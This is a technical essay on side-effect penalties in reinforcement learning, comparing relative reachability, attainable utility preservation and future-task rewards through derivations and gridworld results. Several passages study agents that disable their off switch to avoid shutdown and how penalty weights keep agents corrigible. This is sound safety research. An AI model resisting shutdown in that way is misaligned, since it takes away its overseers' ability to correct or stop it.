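When Krakovna and colleagues submitted their 2020 paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, a reviewer raised the choice between one goal and many using the example of a robot walking through a museum. The reviewer argued that the designer would need a future task for each statue to teach the robot not to knock anything over, while a penalty for irreversible changes would cover all the statues without listing them.

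The researchers agreed that a reward for reversibility covers unforeseen side effects if they make the starting state harder to reach. They replied, citing the paper, that reversibility doesn't distinguish small irreversible effects from large ones and that the starting state is already among the future-task reward's goals.

The return bound supports the reviewer's claim about the first broken statue. A single goal, the museum's original state, registers damage to any statue and limits the loss on every reward. The designer doesn't have to know how many statues there are, and the uniform distribution over states doesn't require a list of them either. With 100 statues that can each be intact or broken, there are 2^100 combinations, and each statue is intact in half of them. Without discounting, a robot that breaks one statue loses access to half of all goals, and the relative reachability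 penalty rises from 0 to 0.5.

The answer about the size of the effect holds only for the first few statues. Breaking a second statue raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking a third raises it to 0.875. The tenth adds less than 0.001, so a robot that has broken nine has almost no reason to spare the rest. Giving each statue its own task, with equal weights, would add 0.01 to the penalty for each one broken, but this requires the list the reviewer wanted to avoid, and a statue missing from it would have no protection.

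## Averaging losses or taking the worst one

Relative reachability barely distinguishes nine broken statues from ten because it averages over every combination of statues. A designer who is more worried about a total loss on a single task could replace the average with a maximum, so that the penalty depends only on the goal that has lost the most. But the largest loss over all goal indicators is always the loss on one particular goal, the baseline state:

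max over y of [ R(b;y) − R(s;y) ] = 1 − R(s;b).

The proof takes two steps. If the goal is b itself, then R(b;b) = 1 and the agent's loss is 1 − R(s;b), so the maximum is at least that large. For any other goal y, an agent in s can go to b first and continue to y from there. This gives R(s;y) ≥ R(s;b) · R(b;y), and therefore

R(b;y) − R(s;y) ≤ (1 − R(s;b)) · R(b;y) ≤ 1 − R(s;b).

The right-hand side is the unreachability penalty, so a version of RR that takes the maximum also gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. In the two-vase world of Krakovna and colleagues, the maximum is 1 after both the first and second breaks, while undiscounted RR rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

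Taking the maximum loss also gives the same result whether the tasks are goal indicators or all rewards between 0 and 1, provided the agent can stay in b. The return bound is then exact, and multiplying it by 1 − γ gives 1 − R(s;b) again.

If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, swapping b and s in the proof shows that the largest change is the greater of 1 − R(s;b) and 1 − R(b;s). For the agent that holds on to the sandwich, the largest loss is 0.01 at γ = 0.99, but the largest absolute change is 1.

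### Distances and estimation errors

The step through b is a form of the triangle inequality. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) defines a distance between states that equals −log R(x;y), and proves that the distance from s to y is at most the distance from s to b plus the distance from b to y. Optimal values always have this property, but the values of a fixed policy may not, as *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) points out.

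This matters because a practical agent has only estimates of R. Suppose the agent has done no damage, but its estimates of the losses on 10,000 goals have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest estimated loss will be about 0.19, and the average truncated loss about 0.02. A designer who wants the maximum can avoid most of this error by estimating 1 − R(s;b) directly, which requires only one goal.

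Another option is to correct the estimates. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) uses path relaxation, which looks for shorter routes through intermediate states. The paper proves that repeating this operation produces distances that obey the triangle inequality. The resulting distances are consistent with each other but not necessarily accurate, since one distance that is far too short can shorten every route that includes it.

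### What a small average can prove

Averaging lets the penalty increase with the amount of damage, but it weakens what a small penalty can prove. Suppose RR, with equal weights on all |S| states, has the value d. The term for b contributes (1 − R(s;b))/|S| to the average and no term is negative, so 1 − R(s;b) is at most |S| · d. Together with the return bound, this gives

worst-case loss ≤ |S| · d / (1 − γ).

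In a world with 10,000 states, d would have to be 0.000005 or less to guarantee that the agent has lost at most 5% of the largest value any reward could offer. A single harmless step can exceed that limit. With γ = 0.99, suppose the step takes the agent one step further from half of the goals, whose reachability was about 0.8. RR is then about 0.004, which is 800 times the limit. The bound is correct, since the whole penalty could come from losing b, but it can't show that the step was harmless.

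The factor |S| is often too pessimistic. Suppose there are m states, including b, that the agent could visit from b and still be certain of returning. If the agent can no longer reach b, it can't reach any of these states either, because each of them would give it a way back to b. Without discounting, the agent loses at least 1 − R(s;b) on every one of the m goals, so

1 − R(s;b) ≤ |S| · d / m.

If a robot can move freely between 50 floor squares, m is at least 50. In a world with 10,000 states, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 200. In the four-state vase world, m is 2 and breaking the vase gives d = 0.5, so the bound is exactly 1. But to calculate m, the designer has to know which changes are reversible.

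### A hundred end states

We can compare the two kinds of average exactly in a simple example. In b, the agent can choose any of n = 100 end states, reach it with certainty and stay there. One of its actions permanently removes k of these states. If the agent is very patient and its values are multiplied by 1 − γ, its value under any reward function is approximately the reward of the best end state it can still reach.

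Under a uniform distribution over the 100 goal indicators, the average loss is k/n. For dense random rewards, the expected value of the largest of n uniform random numbers is n/(n + 1), so the average loss is

n/(n + 1) − (n − k)/(n − k + 1) = k / ((n + 1)(n − k + 1)).

| End states removed | Average loss, goal indicators | Average loss, uniform random rewards | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
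| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0011 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.0097 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.081 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1 |

The worst case is always a reward function that gives 1 to a removed state and 0 to the others.

The ratio between the two averages is approximately the number of remaining end states plus one. The average loss for dense random rewards is therefore large only when few options remain. Increasing the number of removed states from 50 to 99 roughly doubles the average loss for goal indicators, but multiplies it by 50 for dense rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that states with more options tend to have a higher average optimal value. This supports the direction of the effect in the table, but the effect can be as small as one part in 10,000.

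A designer can compensate for a small average loss with a larger β. To make the agent give up a task reward of 0.1 rather than remove a single end state, β must be about 10 with goal indicators and about 1,000 with dense rewards. At these values of β, the penalty for removing 50 states is 5 with goal indicators and 9.8 with dense rewards. An agent whose task requires it to give up many options may then do nothing.

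If k of the n end states are removed, a randomly drawn goal indicator and a randomly drawn dense reward each have probability k/n of losing value. The goal indicator loses value when its goal is among the removed states, and the dense reward does when its best end state is among them. When only one end state is removed, any loss is 1 for the goal indicator but averages about 0.01 for the dense reward. The probability that a randomly drawn dense reward loses more than 0.5 from that removal is less than 1 in 10³².

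### How much a sample can miss

A penalty based on a sample of tasks may not register a loss at all. If the loss affects a share p of the task distribution, the probability that N independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)^N.

With 30 draws, the chance of missing the loss is 74% if one end state is removed, 4% if ten are removed, and about one in a billion if 50 are removed. Reducing the chance of missing a loss that affects 1% of tasks to 5% takes 299 draws.

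Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds. Five draws have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it affects at least 45% of the distribution. Their result therefore suggests that the side effects in those worlds affected a large share of random rewards, as they had expected from the correlation between optimal values. It doesn't show that five draws would detect a loss that affects few rewards.

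An AUP agent never redraws its rewards, so if all 30 miss the end state, the agent never receives a penalty for removing that state. The future-task algorithm of Krakovna and colleagues keeps drawing new goals, so it will draw the removed state many times over a long training run. The estimated average then approaches its correct value, but that value is still only 0.01.

The largest loss in a sample can also support a statement about the rest of the distribution. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008), from the field of robust control, gives the exact number of draws required. Suppose a designer wants to be able to say, with probability at least 1 − δ, that at most a share ε of tasks have a loss greater than the largest one observed. The number of draws must satisfy

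N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The statement fails only if every draw misses the share ε of tasks with the largest losses, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. With 30 draws and 95% confidence, ε is about 9.5%. So if none of 30 independent draws has a loss above 0.05, the designer can conclude with that confidence that at most about a tenth of the distribution has a loss above 0.05. This is true for any number of states and any distribution of losses.

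A statement about gains as well as losses needs more draws. The same paper gives a condition for covering both ends of the range. For a share of 10% and 95% confidence, it requires 46 draws instead of 29.

These results do not limit the loss on the remaining 9.5% of tasks, and the agent may have lost everything on all of them. The results also apply only to the distribution from which the designer draws. If one of the 100 end states disappears, fewer than 1 in 10,000 dense random rewards lose more than 0.05, so a sample of 30 will almost certainly show no such loss. The conclusion about random rewards is correct, but it does not cover someone who wants exactly the state that disappeared.

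### Training on the same draws

The calculation assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the draws, which is false if the agent learned to avoid a penalty based on them. Suppose an agent trains with 30 fixed goal indicators, all different, and its task gives it a small reward for every end state it removes. Its best policy is to keep the 30 end states in the sample and remove the other 70. It then has no loss on any of the 30 draws but a loss on 70% of the distribution. The earlier calculation would have put this share at no more than about 10%.

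*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives a larger bound for designs that have been optimised against the sample. If the design has q free parameters, it is enough to draw

N ≥ (1/ε) · [ ln(1/δ) + (q − 1) + √(2(q − 1) ln(1/δ)) ].

For ε = 10% and 95% confidence, the required sample is 30 draws with one parameter, 208 with 11 and 1,275 with 101. The result applies to convex optimisation problems, and learning a policy usually isn't one, so it is a guide to how quickly the required sample grows with the number of parameters rather than a guarantee for a trained agent.

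The simpler solution is to test the finished agent on new draws. In the example, 30 new goal indicators would almost certainly include some of the 70 lost states. If the designer retrains the agent based on the results, the next test needs new draws.

Turner and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022. They trained AUP agents with 20 random rewards and scored them on 1,000 new ones, assuming that a human would reveal the true reward at step 10. In one gridworld, where the agent should avoid bumping into a person pacing back and forth, the AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty on 493 of the 1,000 rewards. Its average advantage was 1.22, but the median was −0.03. Large gains on a minority of rewards made the average positive, while the penalty made almost no difference on a typical reward.

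### When each rule is right

The average is correct if, as in Theorem 2.9, D is the true distribution of future tasks and the designer wants the best result on average. Suppose the 100 end states are equally likely to be the next goal, and the agent can avoid removing one of them by taking a detour that lowers its reward by 0.05. The expected loss from removing that state is 0.01, so the agent should skip the detour. A penalty based on the maximum counts this 1% chance of a total loss as a certainty, so with a β of 1 the agent gives up 0.05 of reward to avoid an expected loss of 0.01.

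However, the designer rarely knows D, which Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 is hard to specify. They saw existing penalties as ways of finding policies that don't depend much on D, but the size of the average loss can depend on it a great deal. With one end state removed, changing D from goal indicators to uniform random rewards reduces the average loss about 100-fold, so the agent's behaviour would stay the same only if the designer also adjusted β or if the loss were very easy to avoid.

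The cost of an incorrect D can be calculated. Let D′ be the true distribution, and suppose that no task is more than c times as likely under D′ as under D. If the penalty averages truncated losses L(y), then

the sum over y of D′(y) · L(y) ≤ c · the sum over y of D(y) · L(y).

The true expected loss is therefore at most c times the average the designer calculated. If D is uniform over all states and somebody is certain to want one particular state, c is |S|. The earlier bound includes the factor |S| because it assumes nothing about which goal people will choose.

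This suggests a compromise for a designer who trusts D to within a factor of c. The most harmful possible D′ gives the tasks with the largest losses c times their original probability, so the largest possible expected loss is the average over the worst 1/c of the distribution. This average is called conditional value at risk in risk-sensitive control. With c = 10 and 100 end states, the penalty is the average of the ten largest losses. It is 0.1 if one state disappears, 0.5 if five do and 1 if ten or more do. A larger c gives a stronger guarantee, but the penalty then reaches its maximum after fewer states disappear.

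When the tasks belong to different people, the choice also affects who bears the losses. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for others to use. If the agent maximises the average value for the others, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the lowest value, it leaves the doll where the person furthest from it is as close as possible. If it averages but gives no credit for improvements over the starting state, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

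They also combined the two rules, so that the agent first averages over the things each person might want and then takes the lowest of these averages. The probabilities describe uncertainty about each person's wishes, but small gains for many people can't justify a large loss for one. This is reasonable if the designer knows who will use the room next but is unsure what they will want to do there.

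The worst-case loss may be more useful as a limit than as a penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts AUP and the future-task approach, which add a term for protecting options to the reward, with a constraint that is applied first, after which the agent chooses among the acceptable actions by its own objective. A limit on the worst-case loss would give every future user the same guarantee, however much the task is worth. But if the class includes all goals, the limit also forbids making the omelette.

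### A fixed weight on the baseline state

The average gives a weak guarantee because b has a weight of only 1/|S|. A designer can correct this directly by giving the goal indicator for b a fixed weight w, and distributing the rest evenly over all states:

M(s;b) = w · (1 − R(s;b)) + (1 − w) · RR(s;b).

Since neither term is negative, 1 − R(s;b) is at most M/w, and

worst-case loss ≤ M / (w(1 − γ)).

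The number of states no longer appears in the bound. In the earlier example of a harmless step in a world with 10,000 states, RR was 0.004, which gave no guarantee. Suppose the step takes the agent one step away from b, so 1 − R(s;b) is 0.01. With w = 0.1, M is 0.0046, so the agent has lost at most 4.6% of the largest possible value, compared with a true worst case of 1%.

The mixture still increases with further damage once b is unreachable. With two vases, no discounting and w = 0.1, it is 0.55 after the first vase breaks and 0.775 after the second. The mixture gives no incentive to interfere in a deterministic world, because it is never negative and is 0 in the baseline state.

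The mixture has a drawback when the task requires an irreversible change. Suppose a kitchen has ten fragile objects, each either intact or broken, and the cook has to break one of them, an egg. Without discounting, RR is 0.5 after the cook breaks the egg and 0.999 after a fire destroys everything. The difference of 0.499 deters the cook from starting a fire. The mixture multiplies this difference by 1 − w, so the designer has to raise β to restore it.

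| Weight on b | Factor in the bound, 1/w | Gap between egg and fire | Penalty for the egg after restoring the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.449 | 0.61β |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5β |

Here β is the original weight, which gives the egg a penalty of 0.5β. A small w gives most of the benefit. At w = 0.1, the factor in the bound falls from the number of states to 10, and the omelette has to be worth only about a fifth more than before.

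After the egg breaks, M is at least w and the bound no longer rules out any loss. A designer who knows that the task uses up an egg can assign a second fixed weight to the original kitchen state minus one egg. That state is still reachable after the egg breaks, whereas a fire adds the full second weight to the penalty. The designer would have to check that term separately, because the total also includes the goals lost with the egg and so can't prove that the state is still reachable.

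*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) treats one indicator separately for a similar reason. It aims for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. Part of the agent's utility is a version of AUP that averages the changes in k auxiliary utilities, which may include an indicator for whether the off switch works. If the agent disables the switch, that indicator alone changes the average by only 1/k. Nayebi therefore gives the switch its own term, with a larger weight than the AUP term. Few ordinary tasks require the agent to disable its off switch, unlike changing a kitchen from its baseline state, so a large weight on the switch is less likely to prevent useful work.

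Averaging affects the remaining auxiliary utilities in Nayebi's proof too. The weight on the AUP term, α₄, and the weight on the task, α₅, must satisfy

α₄ > (2B/|c|) · α₅,

where the task utility lies between −B and B, and |c| is the size of the impact penalty that has to outweigh the task. If an action completely removes just one of k auxiliary utilities, the penalty is 1/k, so α₄ must be more than 2Bk times α₅. The required weight grows with the number of utilities in the average, just as the bound for RR grows with the number of states.

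### Adjusting the weight after observed losses

Instead of choosing the weight on the penalty in advance, a designer can adjust it as the agent works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses an AUP-style penalty that adds up the absolute differences between the scores of an action and those of a safe baseline action. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight by

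λ_next = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the average loss that the designer is willing to accept and η is the step size. The weight rises after a serious loss and falls after a safe action. If λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action, the paper proves that after T steps

average loss ≤ α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / T.

With α = 0.05, λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 5 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.101 after 1,000 steps and 0.055 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of states, including one chosen by an adversary.

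The proof requires the penalty to be positive for every action other than the baseline action. A fixed sample of tasks may not meet this condition, because an action that affects none of them has a penalty of 0, and no weight on the penalty can deter the agent from taking it. In a deterministic world, we can solve this by adding the state that the baseline action leads to to the set of goals. With discounting, the reachability of that state is below 1 from every other state, so any action that leads to a different state receives some penalty.

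The system must also be able to observe the losses. The paper shows that if every loss is observed within D steps, the bound increases by only D/T. But D could be very large if an agent destroys an option that nobody needs until years later, because the loss may not be apparent before then.

The guarantee limits the average loss over time, so it allows occasional total losses. An average loss of 0.001 over 10,000 steps permits ten total losses, any of which could be a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommends also monitoring individual actions for those risks.

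## What the gridworld experiments compared

By the calculations above, a penalty can be about 100 times smaller with dense random rewards than with goal indicators for the same damage. Four gridworld studies from 2019 to 2022 tested agents with one or both kinds of task. Testing whether the tasks affect behaviour requires comparing two agents whose penalties differ only in the tasks they use.

### Three measures and three baselines

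In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues compared unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility as measures of damage. Attainable utility is a simplified AUP penalty that averages the changes in optimal value over a set of reward functions, without a scaling term. They combined each measure with the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. They also varied the discounting and the difference function where they applied, which gave eight penalties for each baseline. They tested attainable utility only with discounting because it had convergence problems without it.

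The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every action in every state. They trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. A perfect model of the world supplied the outcome of doing nothing. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the value with the best hidden performance score over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

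In Box, an agent with no penalty scored 0 because it pushed the box into the corner. The unreachability penalty also scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. The route that pushes the box into the corner and the careful route both make the starting state unreachable, so both get the maximum unreachability penalty and no value of β favours the careful one. Because unreachability equals the largest loss on any goal indicator, the Box result also shows that penalizing the average loss works better than penalizing the maximum loss on the same tasks.

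In Sushi, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the dish off the belt. With the other two baselines, both scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The two measures differed only in the conveyor-belt version of Vase, which tests for offsetting. With discounting, the truncated difference and the inaction baseline, relative reachability scored 0, but attainable utility avoided offsetting some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues thought convergence problems were the probable cause. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well.

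The comparison between relative reachability and attainable utility is close to clean, since both use the same baselines, difference functions and learning method. However, the paper describes the rewards behind attainable utility only as a set of arbitrary reward functions, without saying how many there were or how they were chosen. If they were dense random rewards, the experiment compared two kinds of task, but if each state had its own reward function, giving 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the two penalties were nearly the same. The paper notes that attainable utility generalises relative reachability in this way, provided the agent cannot reach the rewarded state more than once per episode.

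Choosing β separately for each penalty also removes most of the effect of its size. Box shows how much. The visible reward is 45 on the shortest path and 43 on the careful one. Let P₁ be the total penalty on the shortest path before multiplying by β, and P₂ the total on the careful path. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that an agent that never sets out gets 0, the agent takes the careful path if

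43 − βP₂ > 45 − βP₁ and 43 − βP₂ > 0.

Some value of β satisfies both conditions whenever P₁ is at least 5% larger than P₂. The experiment's eight β values are far apart, but one of them is certain to work if the gap is 16% and the required β is within their range. In the four-state vase world, the ratio is ten with goal indicators and nearly four with the two random draws, and either would be easily large enough to pass Box. The experiment can therefore show that a penalty ranks the two routes correctly, but not whether the same β would work for both kinds of task.

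### Five worlds and thirty random rewards

Turner and colleagues built their 2019 experiments on five worlds, each with one side effect or unwanted behaviour:

- In Options, which is Box under another name, the agent can push a crate into a corner.
- In Damage, a person paces back and forth near the agent's route, and disappears if the agent bumps into them.
- In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch.
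- In Offset, the agent can save a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, the agent can stop a pallet that is moving towards a person.

The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. In Correction, the agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so leaving the task unfinished gave the best result.

The main AUP agent, which used 30 random rewards, passed all five worlds, while the relative reachability agent failed Correction and Offset. But the comparison with two variants of AUP shows that the two penalties differed in more than their tasks.

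| Agent | Tasks | Baseline | Difference function | Worlds failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Random rewards | Stepwise inaction | Absolute | None |
| Inaction AUP | Random rewards | Inaction | Absolute | Offset |
| Decrease AUP | Random rewards | Stepwise inaction | Truncated | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Goal indicators | Inaction | Truncated | Correction, Offset |

An agent using random rewards fails Offset with relative reachability's baseline and fails Correction with its difference function. These two choices are enough to explain both of relative reachability's failures. Turner and colleagues drew the same conclusion and expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds with the stepwise baseline and the absolute difference. They didn't run that agent or one that combined random rewards with both of relative reachability's choices.

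The 2019 results of Krakovna and colleagues support this expectation. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in Box, Sushi and the conveyor-belt Vase, which test for much the same behaviour as Options, Interference and Offset. They tested the off-switch world only with the starting-state and inaction baselines. With the inaction baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch under the truncated difference and left it alone under the absolute difference.

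*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post about both papers, reports that the two teams implemented their comparisons separately and got similar results. The exception was the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world. With that baseline, agents in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues left the switch alone under every penalty, while the AUP agent in the other team's experiments disabled it.

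The relative reachability agent in Turner and colleagues' study also had a penalty weight of 0.2 instead of 0.67, to match earlier published results, and used a goal indicator for every state rather than a sample of 30 tasks. Turner and colleagues started from rewards given at every step and clipped their values to between 0 and 1. If the algorithm clips after every update, the value in the goal state is 1 and the value N steps away is γ^N, which is discounted reachability. The AUP planning agents instead used values that another AUP agent had learned from experience.

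The other agent, model-free AUP, had no model of the world and compared each action with a single step of inaction. It passed every world except Correction. An agent that waits one step can still disable the off switch on the next, so disabling it without waiting adds only 1 to the value of staying on. The planning agents instead compared each action with inaction by looking ahead to step 9, assuming the agent did nothing in the meantime. By then an inactive agent would already have shut down, so their penalty included the full value of avoiding shutdown, close to 250.

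The finding that five random rewards were enough came from model-free AUP, so it doesn't extend to the off switch. By the miss formula, five draws are enough only if a side effect affects a large share of the rewards. In Options, for example, if the crate could occupy four squares before the push and only one afterwards, the push would remove about three quarters of the states. If a random reward's best state is equally likely to be any of the original states, the probability that five draws all miss the loss is then about 0.1%. For a side effect that removes 1% of the states, which is smaller than any in the five worlds, the probability would be 95%.

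### Goal states with and without a baseline

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward against the reversibility reward and an agent with no bonus. They used Sushi, the Vase world with the vase on the shortest path, Box, and a new world called Soko-coin. In Soko-coin, boxes block the agent's way as it collects coins, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing the boxes against walls, where they stay stuck. Collected coins disappear, so the task itself is irreversible.

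The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode for the agents that stored exact values. The unwanted events are interference in Sushi and side effects in the other worlds.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future task, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future task, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

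The figures are averages over ten seeds and the last 1,000 episodes. The agents trained for 50,000 episodes, or a million in Soko-coin, and estimated the future-task reward from samples of ten goals. All converged to the best policy for their combined reward, so the table reflects the incentives rather than mistakes in learning.

Krakovna and colleagues chose β by a stricter rule than in 2019. They tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest one that let the agent earn the full reward for its current task. A designer could follow this rule without knowing which side effects to look for, whereas the earlier rule required the hidden score. But β can still differ between methods.

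The two future-task agents differ only in the baseline, which removes the interference in Sushi and changes nothing in the other three worlds. The comparison between the reversibility reward and the future-task reward without a baseline is more relevant here because those two agents differ only in the task distribution and β. The reversibility reward is the future-task reward with the starting state as its only goal.

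The task distribution can greatly change the agent's behaviour, for better or worse. With a uniform distribution over goals, the agent avoids the side effects in Box and Soko-coin that it causes when the starting state is the only goal. In Sushi, the uniform distribution makes the agent interfere, while the single-goal agent gains nothing by interfering because it can't return to the starting state whatever it does. Both distributions consist of goal indicators. The study has no agent with random rewards, although the paper discusses AUP as a closely related method.

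### Scores on a thousand new rewards

The first three studies scored agents on whether they caused one specific side effect. The 2022 test by Turner and colleagues instead measured how well an agent could pursue each of 1,000 new random rewards after a correction at step 10. It covered both Options and Damage. The score was the discounted reward under the new reward function, including the ten steps before the correction.

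The set-up differed from the 2019 one in two other ways. The episode continued after the agent reached the goal, so an AUP agent could collect many rewards for the same penalty. To offset this, the researchers multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ, which was 0.004. The weight on the unscaled penalty was 0.01.

The experiments scored the agents on 1,000 random rewards, on a reward that reflected what the designer wanted, and on the negation of that reward. The designer's reward gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the other agent's.

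| Test | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards on which AUP did better | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Mean difference on random rewards | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference on random rewards | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the designer's reward | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on its negation | −2 | −20 |

On the designer's reward, the AUP agent has a very large advantage. A penalty of 2 at every step adds up to 500 at γ = 0.996, so both figures are close to the full penalty for a permanent side effect. On the negation, which rewards the side effect, the AUP agent loses very little because it can still cause the side effect after the correction. Its loss of 20 in Damage matches missing a reward of 2 for ten steps. Turner and colleagues concluded that the agent had kept its ability to pursue both a reward function and its opposite.

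The same side effects show up much more weakly in the random rewards. The largest possible difference is 250 for a reward between 0 and 1, and 750 for the designer's reward, which ranges from −2 to 1. As a share of these maximums, the AUP agent's advantage in Options is 63% on the designer's reward and 6% on the average random reward. In Damage, the shares are 66% and 0.5%, respectively. This agrees with the earlier calculations for dense random rewards.

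Turner and colleagues didn't know why the results in Damage were so different from those in Options. One possible reason is that the person keeps moving. When every state has its own random reward, an agent standing still near a pacing person receives a different reward each time the person moves, so it can stay in the best state only if the person disappears. Suppose the agent can stand on any of ten squares and the person alternates between two positions. The best average of two rewards is about 0.81, compared with about 0.91 for the best single reward without the person. For most random rewards, the agent would then do best by bumping into the person.

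An AUP agent that has left the person alone can still do this after the correction, with a short delay. An agent that has already bumped into the person can't undo it, and loses a lot on rewards that are best with the person there. This would produce many small disadvantages for AUP and a few large advantages, which is the pattern in Damage. In Options, the crate stays where it is, so the agent can remain in any state. One could test this explanation by giving the same reward to all states that differ only in the person's position.

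The results also give rough values for the miss formula. If 78% of random rewards detect the side effect in Options and 49% do in Damage, the probability that five draws all miss it would be 0.05% in Options and 3% in Damage, which fits the 2019 finding. These shares are approximate because the scores also include the first ten steps and any delay in reaching the best state.

The study shows that AUP protects some rewards it was not trained on, but not how the task distribution affects that protection. The training rewards and the 1,000 test rewards came from the same uniform distribution, and the only comparison agent had no penalty. An agent trained with 20 goal indicators might have done better or worse on the same tests. Scoring that agent and the one trained with random rewards on new tasks of both kinds would show whether training on each kind protects the other.

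### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean comparison would change only the distribution of tasks and keep the world, baseline, difference function and combining rule the same for every agent. In small worlds, researchers could compute optimal values exactly, so that learning errors wouldn't favour the tasks that are easier to learn. They would multiply the values of every-step rewards by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale as reachability. They could first average over the whole distribution, then test the effect of a finite sample with the same number of draws for each kind of task.

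Choosing the best penalty weight β for each agent can hide a difference in the size of the penalties. Using the same β for both agents would reveal that difference but might suit one of them better. The researchers could instead run each agent with the whole range of weights and plot the damage it causes against the task reward it earns. If the two curves coincide, the task distribution affects only the choice of β. If one agent causes less damage for the same task reward, its task distribution is better for that world.

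The worlds should include small accidents as well as large ones. In the example with 100 end states, dense random rewards needed a very large β to protect a single end state, and that β could put too large a penalty on a task that removes many of them. A test world needs both situations to show this trade-off. The existing worlds mostly contain one large side effect and an easy way to avoid it.

The number of runs also matters, especially for AUP, which keeps the same random rewards throughout training. If 20 agents with different random rewards all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If all of 50 agents succeed, it could still be as high as about 6%.

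No known later study varies only the task distribution. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to much larger worlds with a single randomly generated reward function. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists three limitations of the original AUP: it requires computing optimal values for the auxiliary rewards, has no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantees on how often violations occur. Its method addresses these by changing the scoring functions and how the weight adapts, so it does not settle which tasks a side-effect penalty should use.

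## When there are too many states to list

In a gridworld, an agent can return to exactly the same state. A real robot's position, joint angles and speed are continuous, and small disturbances affect every movement. The robot can get close to a chosen state but will almost never reach it exactly, so the goal indicator for an exact state has an optimal value of 0 from nearly every state.

Designers usually count a goal as reached when the robot comes within some distance ε of it. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, pointed out that with noise in n dimensions, the probability of success shrinks in proportion to ε^n. Suppose noise spreads the robot's final position evenly over a range of 1 in each dimension, and the goal is a box with sides of 0.1. The robot's chance of ending up in the box is one in a hundred in two dimensions and one in a million in six. In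 a deterministic world the optimal value need not fall to zero, because the right actions can lead exactly to the goal, but an agent still learning will rarely stumble on them.

This affects the two reachability penalties in opposite ways. Relative reachability averages the losses on goals whose values are all close to 0, so the penalty is close to 0 whatever the agent does. The unreachability penalty, 1 − R(s;b), jumps to 1 as soon as the agent moves, because it can never again reach b exactly, and the return bound then rules out nothing.

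### Rescaling the reward at a goal

Ollivier corrects the vanishing values by dividing the reward at a goal s* by ρ(s*), the probability of that state in the training data:

r(s) = 1[s = s*] / ρ(s*).

In a continuous space, a goal-state task can be defined as a limit. The designer gives a reward of 1/ρ(B) anywhere in a small ball B around the goal, where ρ(B) is the share of the training data inside the ball. As the ball shrinks, the chance of reaching it and the share of data inside it shrink together, so the value can approach a finite positive number.

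For example, suppose a robot can aim for any point on a track of length 1, but noise spreads its stopping point evenly over a stretch of 0.1. The training data cover the track evenly, so stopping in a target of width w gives a reward of 1/w. The robot does this with probability w/0.1, so the target's value is 10 however small w is. If a damaged wheel doubles the spread to 0.2, the value falls to 5. Without the rescaling, both values would tend to 0 as w shrinks, and so would the difference between them.

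The rescaling also helps with learning. Blier and Ollivier showed that an algorithm can calculate the contribution of these infinitely narrow rewards instead of waiting to observe one, because every state the agent visits reaches the goal located there. For a fixed goal, rescaling does not change how the values rank states and actions.

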